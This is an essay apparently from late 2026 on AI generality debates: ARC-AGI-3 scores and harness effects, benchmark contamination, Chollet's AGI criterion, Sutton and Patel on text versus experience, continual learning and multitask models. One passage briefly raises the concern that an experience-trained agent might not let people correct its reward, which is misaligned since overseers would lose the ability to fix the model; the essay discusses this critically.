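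The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep working from it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under this harness and 62.7% under the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, so keeping its earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking harder about each move.

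On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a difference of about eight times. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

But it would be a mistake to dismiss the 99.9% as a product of the harness. ARC Prize has good reason to distrust harnesses that people build for these games. In its own tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a kind of game its designers had prepared for, but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter, however, contains no strategies for the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet had proposed a sensible rule in July 2026: a harness is unfair if it was made for the benchmark, and fair if it uses general settings open to every customer. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter is probably the better guide to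 what Astra can do. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it treats all their models alike.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded, and it acknowledged that Astra had proved this wrong. But Astra's cheaper run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they finished the game.

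### Whether developers bought these scores too

Chollet's argument implies that once a test is well known, developers will find a way to buy skill at it. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or by accident. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The test's secret puzzles then look much like ones the model has practised.

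The clearest evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3's secret games deliberately differ from its public ones, which was meant to make the benchmark harder to prepare for. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one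 that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

In terms of Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what it needs to. Counting actions is a good way to measure the experience a model gets inside the game, but it doesn't measure P, the knowledge the model already had. ARC Prize can't inspect a commercial model's training data to find out. Astra and the human testers may have started with very different prior knowledge.

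However, a model that trains on thousands of games and then beats people at games it wasn't trained on has a much broader ability than skill at chess. Branwen's case for scaling included this effect, in agents trained on thousands of video game levels. If training on enough kinds of task produces ability at other kinds, then training for skill is a route to generality, and Chollet's distinction between the two becomes a matter of how far the ability transfers.

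The evidence on transfer is mixed. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, which scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its training in inferring rules from grids was almost no use in the games that make up ARC-AGI-3. Games also require exploration and a long memory, so this isn't a clean test, but a person who could solve four fifths of ARC-AGI-2 would surely get past a few tutorials. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had meanwhile reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Google and Anthropic each had a model above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test no longer showed any gap for the strongest models.

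### Moving the bar

Critics of AI skeptics have long complained that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, somebody says the test never measured intelligence. Chollet replied in 2019 that we take skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence because people need general intelligence to become good at it. The sign is unreliable for machines, which can get the skill some other way. In his view, the mistake was to use skill as the measure at all, and people who notice this after each milestone are not changing their standard.

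That is a fair defence of rejecting chess. It works less well for ARC, which Chollet designed to avoid the mistake. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 lasted no more than sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. ARC Prize calls the gap it tries to measure "a moving target".

Chollet did give a fixed criterion in December 2024, however. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This allows any number of new tests, because each one that untrained people pass and the best models fail is new evidence of a gap. It also means that skeptics would be wrong if nobody could create such a test anymore.

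Skeptics may be close to losing this argument. ARC Prize now says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people can do neither on request. Such a test would no longer be easy for humans and hard for AI, and skeptics would find it hard to answer the charge that the bar had moved.

### Chollet's position in 2026

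In 2024 Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn money away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated the remark in 2026 without acknowledging that anything had changed. The remark looks worse now, because systems built around language models have passed every test that Chollet devised to expose their limits.

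Chollet's position had already shifted by then. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It also maintains that their reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning does not, and that efficient adaptation leading to major innovations is still "well outside our reach". Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's September post on Astra before it appeared. The post describes a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but stops short of calling Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

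Greg Brockman, by contrast, said at Astra's launch that people may look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation is a poor explanation of the ARC result, since the two harnesses differ in what the model can remember, but the wider doubt about a closed set of puzzles is reasonable.

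Even if Chollet is right, his argument gives little support to the people who dismissed AI risk in the 2010s. ARC Prize writes that current reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, and it expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. If so, developers can keep adding skills domain by domain for as long as they can afford the data and the checks, and a system with enough of those skills could do serious harm without meeting his definition of intelligence.

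## Sutton against language models: human text or experience

Chollet doubted that larger language models would become general, while Sutton doubts that they are a good example of the bitter lesson. Many people cite his 2019 essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but he told Patel in September 2025 that such models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". In each of the essay's historical cases, methods that relied on human knowledge did well for a while and then lost.

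Sutton objects to the route that most of the industry has taken toward general AI, but he is not skeptical of general AI itself. He told an audience at MIT that the core of an intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code, according to *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

### Why text might be a ceiling

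Sutton counts language models as both a positive and a negative example. He explained why in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his business partner. Training on the internet let engineers use vastly more computation, and the models became much more capable. But the internet is finite, and Sutton thinks the world is far bigger than everything people have stored there. A method that depends on text will therefore eventually stop improving, while one that gathers its own data can continue.

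In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, and Sutton describe three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning matched or beat people at backgammon, Go and Dota 2, but only in closed problems with an exactly defined reward. In the era of human data, models became broad because they were trained on text, which contains examples of a huge variety of tasks, but they lost the earlier systems' ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect agents in the era of experience to have both breadth and the ability to make their own discoveries.

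Silver and Sutton concede a lot to the scaling hypothesis in this history. They credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality", whereas reinforcement learning without human data had produced narrow systems (even AlphaZero and MuZero needed a separate agent for each game). But they argue that imitation can't take a system far past the people it imitates.

Their best illustration is a thought experiment. An AI trained to reason like human experts might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, by God 1,000 years ago, and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. A system that learns only from what people have written has no such way to test the ideas it inherits.

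The same ceiling applies when people grade a model's answers, because the model can't learn a strategy that the graders fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, signals that come from the consequences of an action. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while a report from somebody who ate the cake and found it good is a grounded reward. They also suggest letting users choose the goal. If someone asked an assistant to improve her fitness, its reward could combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and her later complaints would adjust the formula.

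They add that even one reward, pursued well enough in a complex environment, might produce broad intelligence, because succeeding would take many different skills. Branwen's argument about text has the same form, with prediction in place of reward. Neither argument shows that any affordable training run would get that far.

Silver and Sutton admit that such agents would be more dangerous in some respects. The agents would act for long periods with fewer chances for people to step in, and their reasoning might be harder to interpret once it no longer resembled human thought. Silver and Sutton also argue that physical experiments take time, which might slow down AI that improves itself. They say people could correct a bad reward as problems appeared, but this assumes that the agent would let them.

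### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model has no way to find out that it was wrong. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that leads to reward, so an agent can test its beliefs. The method he is best known for, temporal-difference learning, does this continually. The agent keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from each situation, and corrects it after every step:

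V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, takes a knight, and then raises its estimate to 80%. The bracket is 0.3. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.53, and the program becomes more likely to play that move again, so it learns from the move before the game is over. Sutton thinks the same process could guide a ten-year project, such as building a company.

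He told Patel that nothing in a language model does the job of that bracket. The model can predict what a person would say, but its parameters don't change if the user's reply is unexpected. Patel answered that this is exactly what happens in training, where the model predicts the next token and adjusts when the actual token is unexpected. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model ought to say, so it gives no information about how the world would respond.

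The difference is real, but Sutton overstates it. Text contains laboratory results, records of chess games and conversations in which the second speaker answers the first, and a model that predicts those well has learned something about how one event leads to another. But it hasn't chosen an action and found out what happens. His claim that language models have no goals was also out of date by 2025, since developers were already using reinforcement learning to train them to solve problems with checkable answers. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that these had a goal. He said mathematics was a special case because a computer can work out the consequences of a step, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

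### Rogers: games are free and text is not

Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen wrote the ICLR Blogposts essay on the bitter lesson that lists the faults of current language models. She agrees with Sutton that these models depend on human knowledge, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

Rogers begins with a loophole in Sutton's argument. Sutton warned researchers against building their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, but he said little about knowledge that other people have put into the training data. Rogers argues that if depending on human knowledge is a weakness, it is still a weakness when the knowledge comes from text, and that scaling has made language models depend on it more.

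Rogers thinks readers wrongly generalised from chess and Go, where self-play supplies as much data as a program needs, on the positions it needs, and every result is equally reliable. But people have to write text before a model can train on it, so developers must take what exists, and its quality depends on why the author wrote it. Synthetic text, which one model writes for another to learn from, doesn't remove the problem. In her slides for the ICLR Blogposts track, Rogers says that it can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. A developer can generate thousands of extra summaries to teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them still have to come from people.

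She also says that, in practice, developers select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the older method of writing rules by hand, with hundreds of sampled examples in place of each rule. A random sample of text covers the common patterns of language well, but the rare ones are hard to cover because nobody knows which of them the model has missed.

Sutton concludes that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. Rogers doubts that anything can replace human input when the goal is to model human knowledge, and she wants the field to pay and credit the people who supply it. She is also wary of letting systems learn by trial and error on the public, because customers would suffer from the mistakes of a customer-service chatbot trained that way.

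Her argument is strongest for matters that people settle among themselves, such as what a phrase means in a dialect or what a country's law requires, because no amount of practice in a simulator would reveal them. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer even if no person has written it down.

Sutton and Javed also object to synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake". Javed asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. For a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, a company would need experts to work out what good training data looked like, but it wouldn't need them if the drone learned from its own flights. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulators, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and correct the simulators. He is applying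 Brooks's rule of counting all the human work, but to support a method with less built in.

### Patel's reply: imitation as a starting point

A week after the interview, Patel defended the industry's approach in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepted that most future learning would come from experience but argued that text is a good place to start. Ilya Sutskever had compared pretraining data to fossil fuel. Patel added that a fuel can run out without being a dead end, since nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels.

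He also thinks the two kinds of learning are closer than Sutton allows. Predicting a token can count as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, in which the model guesses and gets a reward according to how well it guessed. The difference is in how much each episode teaches. If a model attempts a task and learns only whether it succeeded, with success probability p, the information it gets is at most

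H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when success and failure are equally likely, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. At a 1% success rate it provides 0.08 bits, and at one in a million about 0.00002. GPT-3's loss was about 2.5 bits per token, so a text of 10,000 tokens contains about 25,000 bits of surprise for the model, though much of that is noise. Text is a rich source of information for a model that knows little, and reward becomes useful once the model succeeds reasonably often.

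This explains why trial and error has trouble getting started in open-ended tasks. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing any particular 20-token program. So Patel is very plausibly right that nobody could have trained a model to write whole applications by reward alone, without first training it on text.

In the interview, Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", and guessed that people become psychologically locked into the approach. This part of his answer is a forecast about researchers, not a reason to think that a text-trained model learns badly from experience.

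They also argued about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody can work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so young people have to copy their elders. Sutton called this copying a small addition to trial and error, and said that if we understood a squirrel we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. A comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* fairly points out that Sutton was thinking of infants and Patel of science and engineering. The abilities Patel had in mind matter more for AI risk, because a system that can't climb a tree could still do great harm through code or chemistry.

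Their disagreement has since narrowed. Patel had already conceded that a system that starts from nothing will probably eventually beat the best systems of its day, and that if language models reach general AI first, their successors will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". But Javed doubts that anyone could add the new methods to an existing language model. He thinks developers would have to train a new one from scratch, with algorithms that learn how to learn while they learn the text.

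### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over an earlier AlphaGo is a poor test of imitation, because the programs differed in much more than their use of human games. DeepMind's 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper contains two better comparisons.

In the first, the team trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. It started out stronger than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that imitation alone has a ceiling, and Patel doesn't dispute that.

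The second comparison bears directly on his proposal. The program AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning and search algorithms as AlphaGo Zero, but it trained on human games before self-play. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. That score corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. At the historical rate that Thompson and colleagues found for Go, a program would need roughly thirty times the computing power to gain as much.

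Patel had written that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at a large enough scale. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master suggests that it can do harm. The result isn't conclusive, because Master also used hand-designed input features and quick simulated games, which AlphaGo Zero lacked, and either might have held Master back. But the version that started from human games beat Lee Sedol nineteen months before DeepMind announced its self-taught successor. If general AI follows the same order, people will first reach it by starting from human data, as Patel expects, and systems that learn from their own experience will then surpass it, as Sutton expects.

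There is also a reason to doubt that it will follow the same order. Two players who move at random still finish a game of Go, and one of them wins. AlphaGo Zero therefore had a useful signal from its first game, but a random network learning to write programs would not have one at the start.

### Mathematics: reward on top of text

Silver and Sutton's main example from recent AI is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. It first trained on about 100,000 proofs written by people. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more through trial and error with the proof checker. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton stress that it found proofs quite unlike those of human mathematicians. The generated proofs outnumbered the human ones by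 a thousand to one, which supports their forecast, but AlphaProof started from the human ones, as Patel would have recommended.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the division of labour more clearly. The Chinese company DeepSeek announced it in January 2025 and described its training in the paper that Silver and Sutton quote. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but not trained further to follow instructions. They gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and let it write out its reasoning. Simple rules rewarded it for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and separately for using the required format. At this stage, nobody showed the model worked solutions or graded its reasoning.

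During this training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer on their own, and it began rechecking its work and trying other approaches.

This is a striking result for learning from reward, because the team had not demonstrated the behaviour it got. But the starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final 71.0%. At that initial success rate, each attempt yields about 0.6 bits by the formula above, so reward was informative from the start, thanks to the model's training on text. That text also included a great deal of mathematics. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to reason, or to use reliably the methods it had already learned from people. We can't tell which from the score.

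R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the version it meant people to use, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. It went through several more stages of training than R1-Zero, so the examples may not have caused the improvement, but they evidently didn't lock the model into a worse way of reasoning.

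Rogers's distinction applies well to both systems. They needed human text to start, then improved by practice in fields where a computer can check the answer. Patel himself notes that the people who build these training environments decide which skills they teach, so human choices remain part of the method after the human examples are gone.

### Learning during use

Most of a language model's lifetime computation goes into running it for customers, and the model typically learns nothing permanent from this use. Sutton regards this as the worst waste in the current approach. He insists on learning during use because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything beforehand. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what her particular clients want, which no training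 set could have contained.

The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training moves every weight by a step of the same basic size η, so an update on one new example can damage what the network knew about everything else. Sutton's proposal is to give each weight its own step size,

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

and to let the system learn the step sizes as well. Most would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge, and a few would be large. His second proposal deals with a different failure, in which a network that trains for a long time becomes unable to learn anything new. In experiments by his group at Alberta, a network learned 2,000 tasks one after another, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a model with no hidden layers. The group's continual backpropagation,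 published in *Nature* in 2024, regularly replaces a few little-used units with fresh random ones, and networks trained this way kept their ability to learn. The tasks were small, however, and none involved language.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to develop these ideas. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, because the memory alone would probably need more than 20 watts. Sutton argues that computing efficiency, which doubles every 18 months, will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the lab needs a 2,000-watt version now. The lab's first research post compared the standard training method, which absorbs noise along with the pattern, with a method that gives credit only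 to signals that predict something. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the new method learned the real pattern and the standard one did not.

Sutton does not yet have a system that rivals language models. OaK (options and knowledge), the architecture he described at MIT, would set itself sub-problems, learn skills that solve them, and build a model of the world from what those skills achieve. The Tech reported that he said of reliable continual learning, "We don't have it yet," and gave that as the main reason he had no large examples to show.

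Language models have begun to learn during use in limited ways. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which collects data from many users of its code-completion model and updates the weights in one large batch. This avoids the damage caused by updating on single examples, but it doesn't let one user teach the model something of her own. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, published in February 2026, goes a little further by using a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of changes to a language model's weights.

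The other route keeps the weights fixed and relies on the model's context, the text in front of it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this doesn't count as learning, since "the weights never change". But his own paper with Silver defines learning by trial and error more broadly, with a footnote that allows adaptation by any means, including within the context. By that definition GPT-6 Astra learned a good deal in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it worked out unfamiliar rules with fixed weights and did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But those games are short, and a context may not be able to hold the lessons of a whole career. Patel suggests that a model might learn to retrain itself on what it has seen, though researchers have told him that the simplest version works badly.

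### What would decide it

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and started Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026), which is now attempting the experiment that Sutton's view calls for. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company will use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. If its agents match text-trained models at a wide range of useful tasks, Patel's claim that text is a necessary first step will be wrong.

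Failure would be harder to interpret. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better when a laboratory switches to the new methods, so an agent that trails in 2027 could still be on the right track. This is Nielsen's complaint about the word "ultimately" again. A fairer test would follow the experiments on images, which compared two designs at several sizes. Researchers would train two copies of one network, the first on text and the second on nothing, and then give both the same reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. They would repeat this with ten and a hundred times as much experience and plot the gap:

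gap(E) = score with text(E) − score without text(E)

where E is the amount of experience. If the copy without text never starts to improve, or the gap stays wide, Patel is right about any computation people can afford. A gap that shrinks to zero would confirm his guess that human data merely stops helping, and one that turned negative would put Sutton's lesson on the same footing as in Go. Rogers would expect the answer to depend on the task, with the gap closing for proofs and programs but remaining for anything that only people can tell the machine.

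The dispute about learning during use needs a different experiment, which a company could run now. The company would give two copies of a model the same job for a year. One copy would keep its weights fixed and write notes for itself, while the other would update its weights from its experience. If the copy with notes did as well on new problems in that job after the year, Sutton would be wrong to insist that the weights must change.

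## Whether the bitter lesson predicted multitask generality

By the time Sutton and Patel argued about text and experience in 2025, a single language model could translate, write programs and solve competition mathematics. That is close to what the skeptics of the 2010s thought nobody knew how to build. Whether this vindicates the bitter lesson, as its admirers often claim, depends on what Sutton and the advocates of scaling predicted, and when.

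To answer skepticism about narrow AI, the bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis needed to predict multitask generality, the ability of one set of trained parameters to do many tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for.

### One method, a new player for every game

AlphaZero had a general method but no multitask generality. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm, network layout and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the random noise that made the program try unfamiliar moves to the usual number of legal moves in each game. But they trained "a separate instance" for each game, starting from random parameters. Each run used 5,000 of Google's chips to play games and 64 to train the network.

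| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Chip-hours of self-play | Numbers in the input | Moves the output covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 45,000 | 7,616 | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 60,000 | 29,322 | 11,259 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 170,000 | 6,137 | 362 |

The chess network took as input 7,616 numbers describing a chess position and could output only chess moves, so it could not process a Go position. In 100-game matches, the chess player beat Stockfish, a leading program full of handwritten chess knowledge, 28 times and drew the other 72, and the shogi player beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program could be both general and strong, which is right if "general" describes the algorithm rather than each trained network.

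MuZero, which searched with a learned model instead of the rules, widened the method further. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, applied it to the three board games and to 57 Atari video games. Each board game had 1,016 chips to itself. Each Atari game had 40 chips for 12 hours, which paid for about ten years' worth of play. Researchers compare Atari scores with a human tester's as follows:

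normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero agent for each of 57 Atari games. Most of the agents played far better than people, but a few played very badly. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points, the human tester earned 30.5 and MuZero earned 864. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, MuZero's Breakout score was 2,999%. Its median across the 57 games was 2,041%, but it scored 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,753.

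Toby Ord accurately described MuZero as a general framework for making specialists. Patel told Sutton that Ord had also wondered whether reinforcement learning could learn only one thing at a time, because rewards contain so little information. Sutton did not think it was so limited. He said that a person lives in one world, and that chess and Atari are different situations within it. He added that MuZero's designers had not aimed to build one agent for all the games.

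He then conceded more than Patel had asked for, saying that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", meaning that learning in one situation isn't helping in another. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tried things until they found a representation that worked. If he is right, the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect generality, because generality comes from the kind of human ingenuity that Brooks said every success needed.

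### One network for several tasks

Other researchers did want one network for many tasks. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, trained a single network on eight at once. It recognised speech, sorted photographs into categories, captioned pictures, worked out the grammar of sentences, and translated between English and German and between English and French in both directions. Small sub-networks converted images, sound and text into a common format, and a large shared body did most of the computation. A command at the start of the output, such as "To-Parse-Tree", told the network which task to do. (All seven researchers also helped to introduce the transformer that same month.)

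The network was mediocre compared with specialized systems. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 86% of photographs, compared with 95% for the best system of the time. Its English-to-French translations scored 30.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, while the best system scored 40.5.

Kaiser and colleagues also compared the network with copies of the same design that each learned a single task. Joint training lowered accuracy on photographs only slightly, from 67% to 66%. On speech, for which they had little data, it raised accuracy per token from 23% to 41%. The network got the grammar of 11.7% of sentences entirely right when it trained on grammar alone, 12.7% when it also trained on photographs, and 14.5% when it trained on all eight tasks. This is some evidence of the transfer that Sutton says nobody sees, but it is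 weak because the joint network also had a larger pool of sub-networks to draw on, 240 in each of two layers instead of 60.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce, June 2018) took a different approach to the same problem. It turned ten language tasks into one by writing each as a question about a passage. For a translation, the user supplied an English sentence and asked "What is the translation from English to German?" For a database query, the user supplied the names of the table's columns and asked for the translation from English to SQL. The network needed no separate parts for separate tasks, because the question specified the task.

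A single network learned all ten tasks, each scored out of 100. The best such network scored 571.7 in total, nearly matching the 586.1 total for ten separately trained networks. McCann and colleagues consider the second total not well defined, because someone would still have to decide which network to use each time. The totals also hide a lot of interference between tasks. The score for German translation fell from 25.5 to 13.7 when the network was trained on the other tasks too, while the score for extracting kinds of facts not seen in training rose from 15.6 to 34.7.

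Reinforcement learning had its own version of interference. Hessel, Soyer and Espeholt (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, wrote of the usual agents that the learning algorithm was general, "but each solution is not". An agent that learns several games at once tends to neglect some of them, because a perfect score in Pong is 21 and a good score in Atlantis is over a million. If the agent learns from raw scores, Atlantis will dominate every update. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the scores for each game, and trains on

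adjusted score = (score − μ) / σ

so that every game counts about equally. With this correction, one agent with a single set of weights exceeded median human performance on the 57 Atari games. That answers Ord's question, since reinforcement learning can learn many things at once. But the agent trained on the same 57 games that the researchers tested it on, and nobody had reason to think it could play a 58th.

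### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gato

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, a month before Sutton's essay. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) stated their claim in the paper's title, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained the model only to predict the next token in text from 8 million web pages. Then they tried to get it to do tasks by arranging the input so that the answer would be the natural continuation. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article. To get a translation, they listed a few sentences with their translations, joined each pair with an equals sign, and left the last pair unfinished.

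GPT-2 was bad at most of the tasks it was tested on, but nobody had trained it to do them. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French to English scored 11.5 on BLEU, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. But Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data, so GPT-2 had learned what it could from the roughly 10 megabytes of French they found left over. It also answered questions about a passage well enough to match some systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of that task.

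GPT-3 was good at many tasks. Brown and colleagues tested it with zero, one or several examples of the task in the input. Its BLEU score for translating French to English was 21.2 with none, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with several. The last score beat the best supervised system they listed. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the sums, they searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17.

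Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats the gain from examples as the main discovery. In its account, GPT-2 could do common tasks, while GPT-3 could learn a new one from a few examples in its input. The blogger nostalgebraist disputed this in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), arguing that nobody learns French from a few dozen sentences, so the examples must be doing something else. Another writer, janus, had found that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often failed completely, for instance by repeating the French sentence. The examples seemed mostly to indicate that the task was translation, which GPT-3 could already do.

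On this view, part of the jump from 21.2 to 39.2 comes from GPT-3 identifying the requested task. This is a good objection to Branwen's description of how GPT-3 works, but a much weaker objection to the argument about narrowness, because the skeptics said there was no system that could do many tasks and needed only to identify which one the user wanted.

nost had a second complaint. On most of the paper's tests GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a language model some 500 times smaller, after engineers had trained BERT-Large further on each task. GPT-3's extra size had therefore not obviously made it cleverer. But the BERT-Large result took a separate round of training, and produced a separate set of parameters, for every task. GPT-3 did them all with one.

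In May 2022 DeepMind extended the idea beyond text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) converted images, words, button presses and a robot arm's movements into tokens and trained one transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on them. The model, Gato, could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It scored more than half as high as an expert on about 450 of 604 tasks.

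Gato learned its games and simulated control tasks largely by imitating recordings of specialist agents that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind thus built a general system from the behavior of many narrow ones, a route the skeptics overlooked in step 3 of their argument. This took a lot of effort, though, because somebody had to train the specialists first.

### Why text produced what separate games did not

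AlphaZero adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at and p is the network's own. The last term just keeps the parameters θ small. Every quantity here concerns one game, however many chips DeepMind uses. A language model's loss is equally simple, but the next token might be the end of a sum, the second half of a translation or the answer to a riddle.

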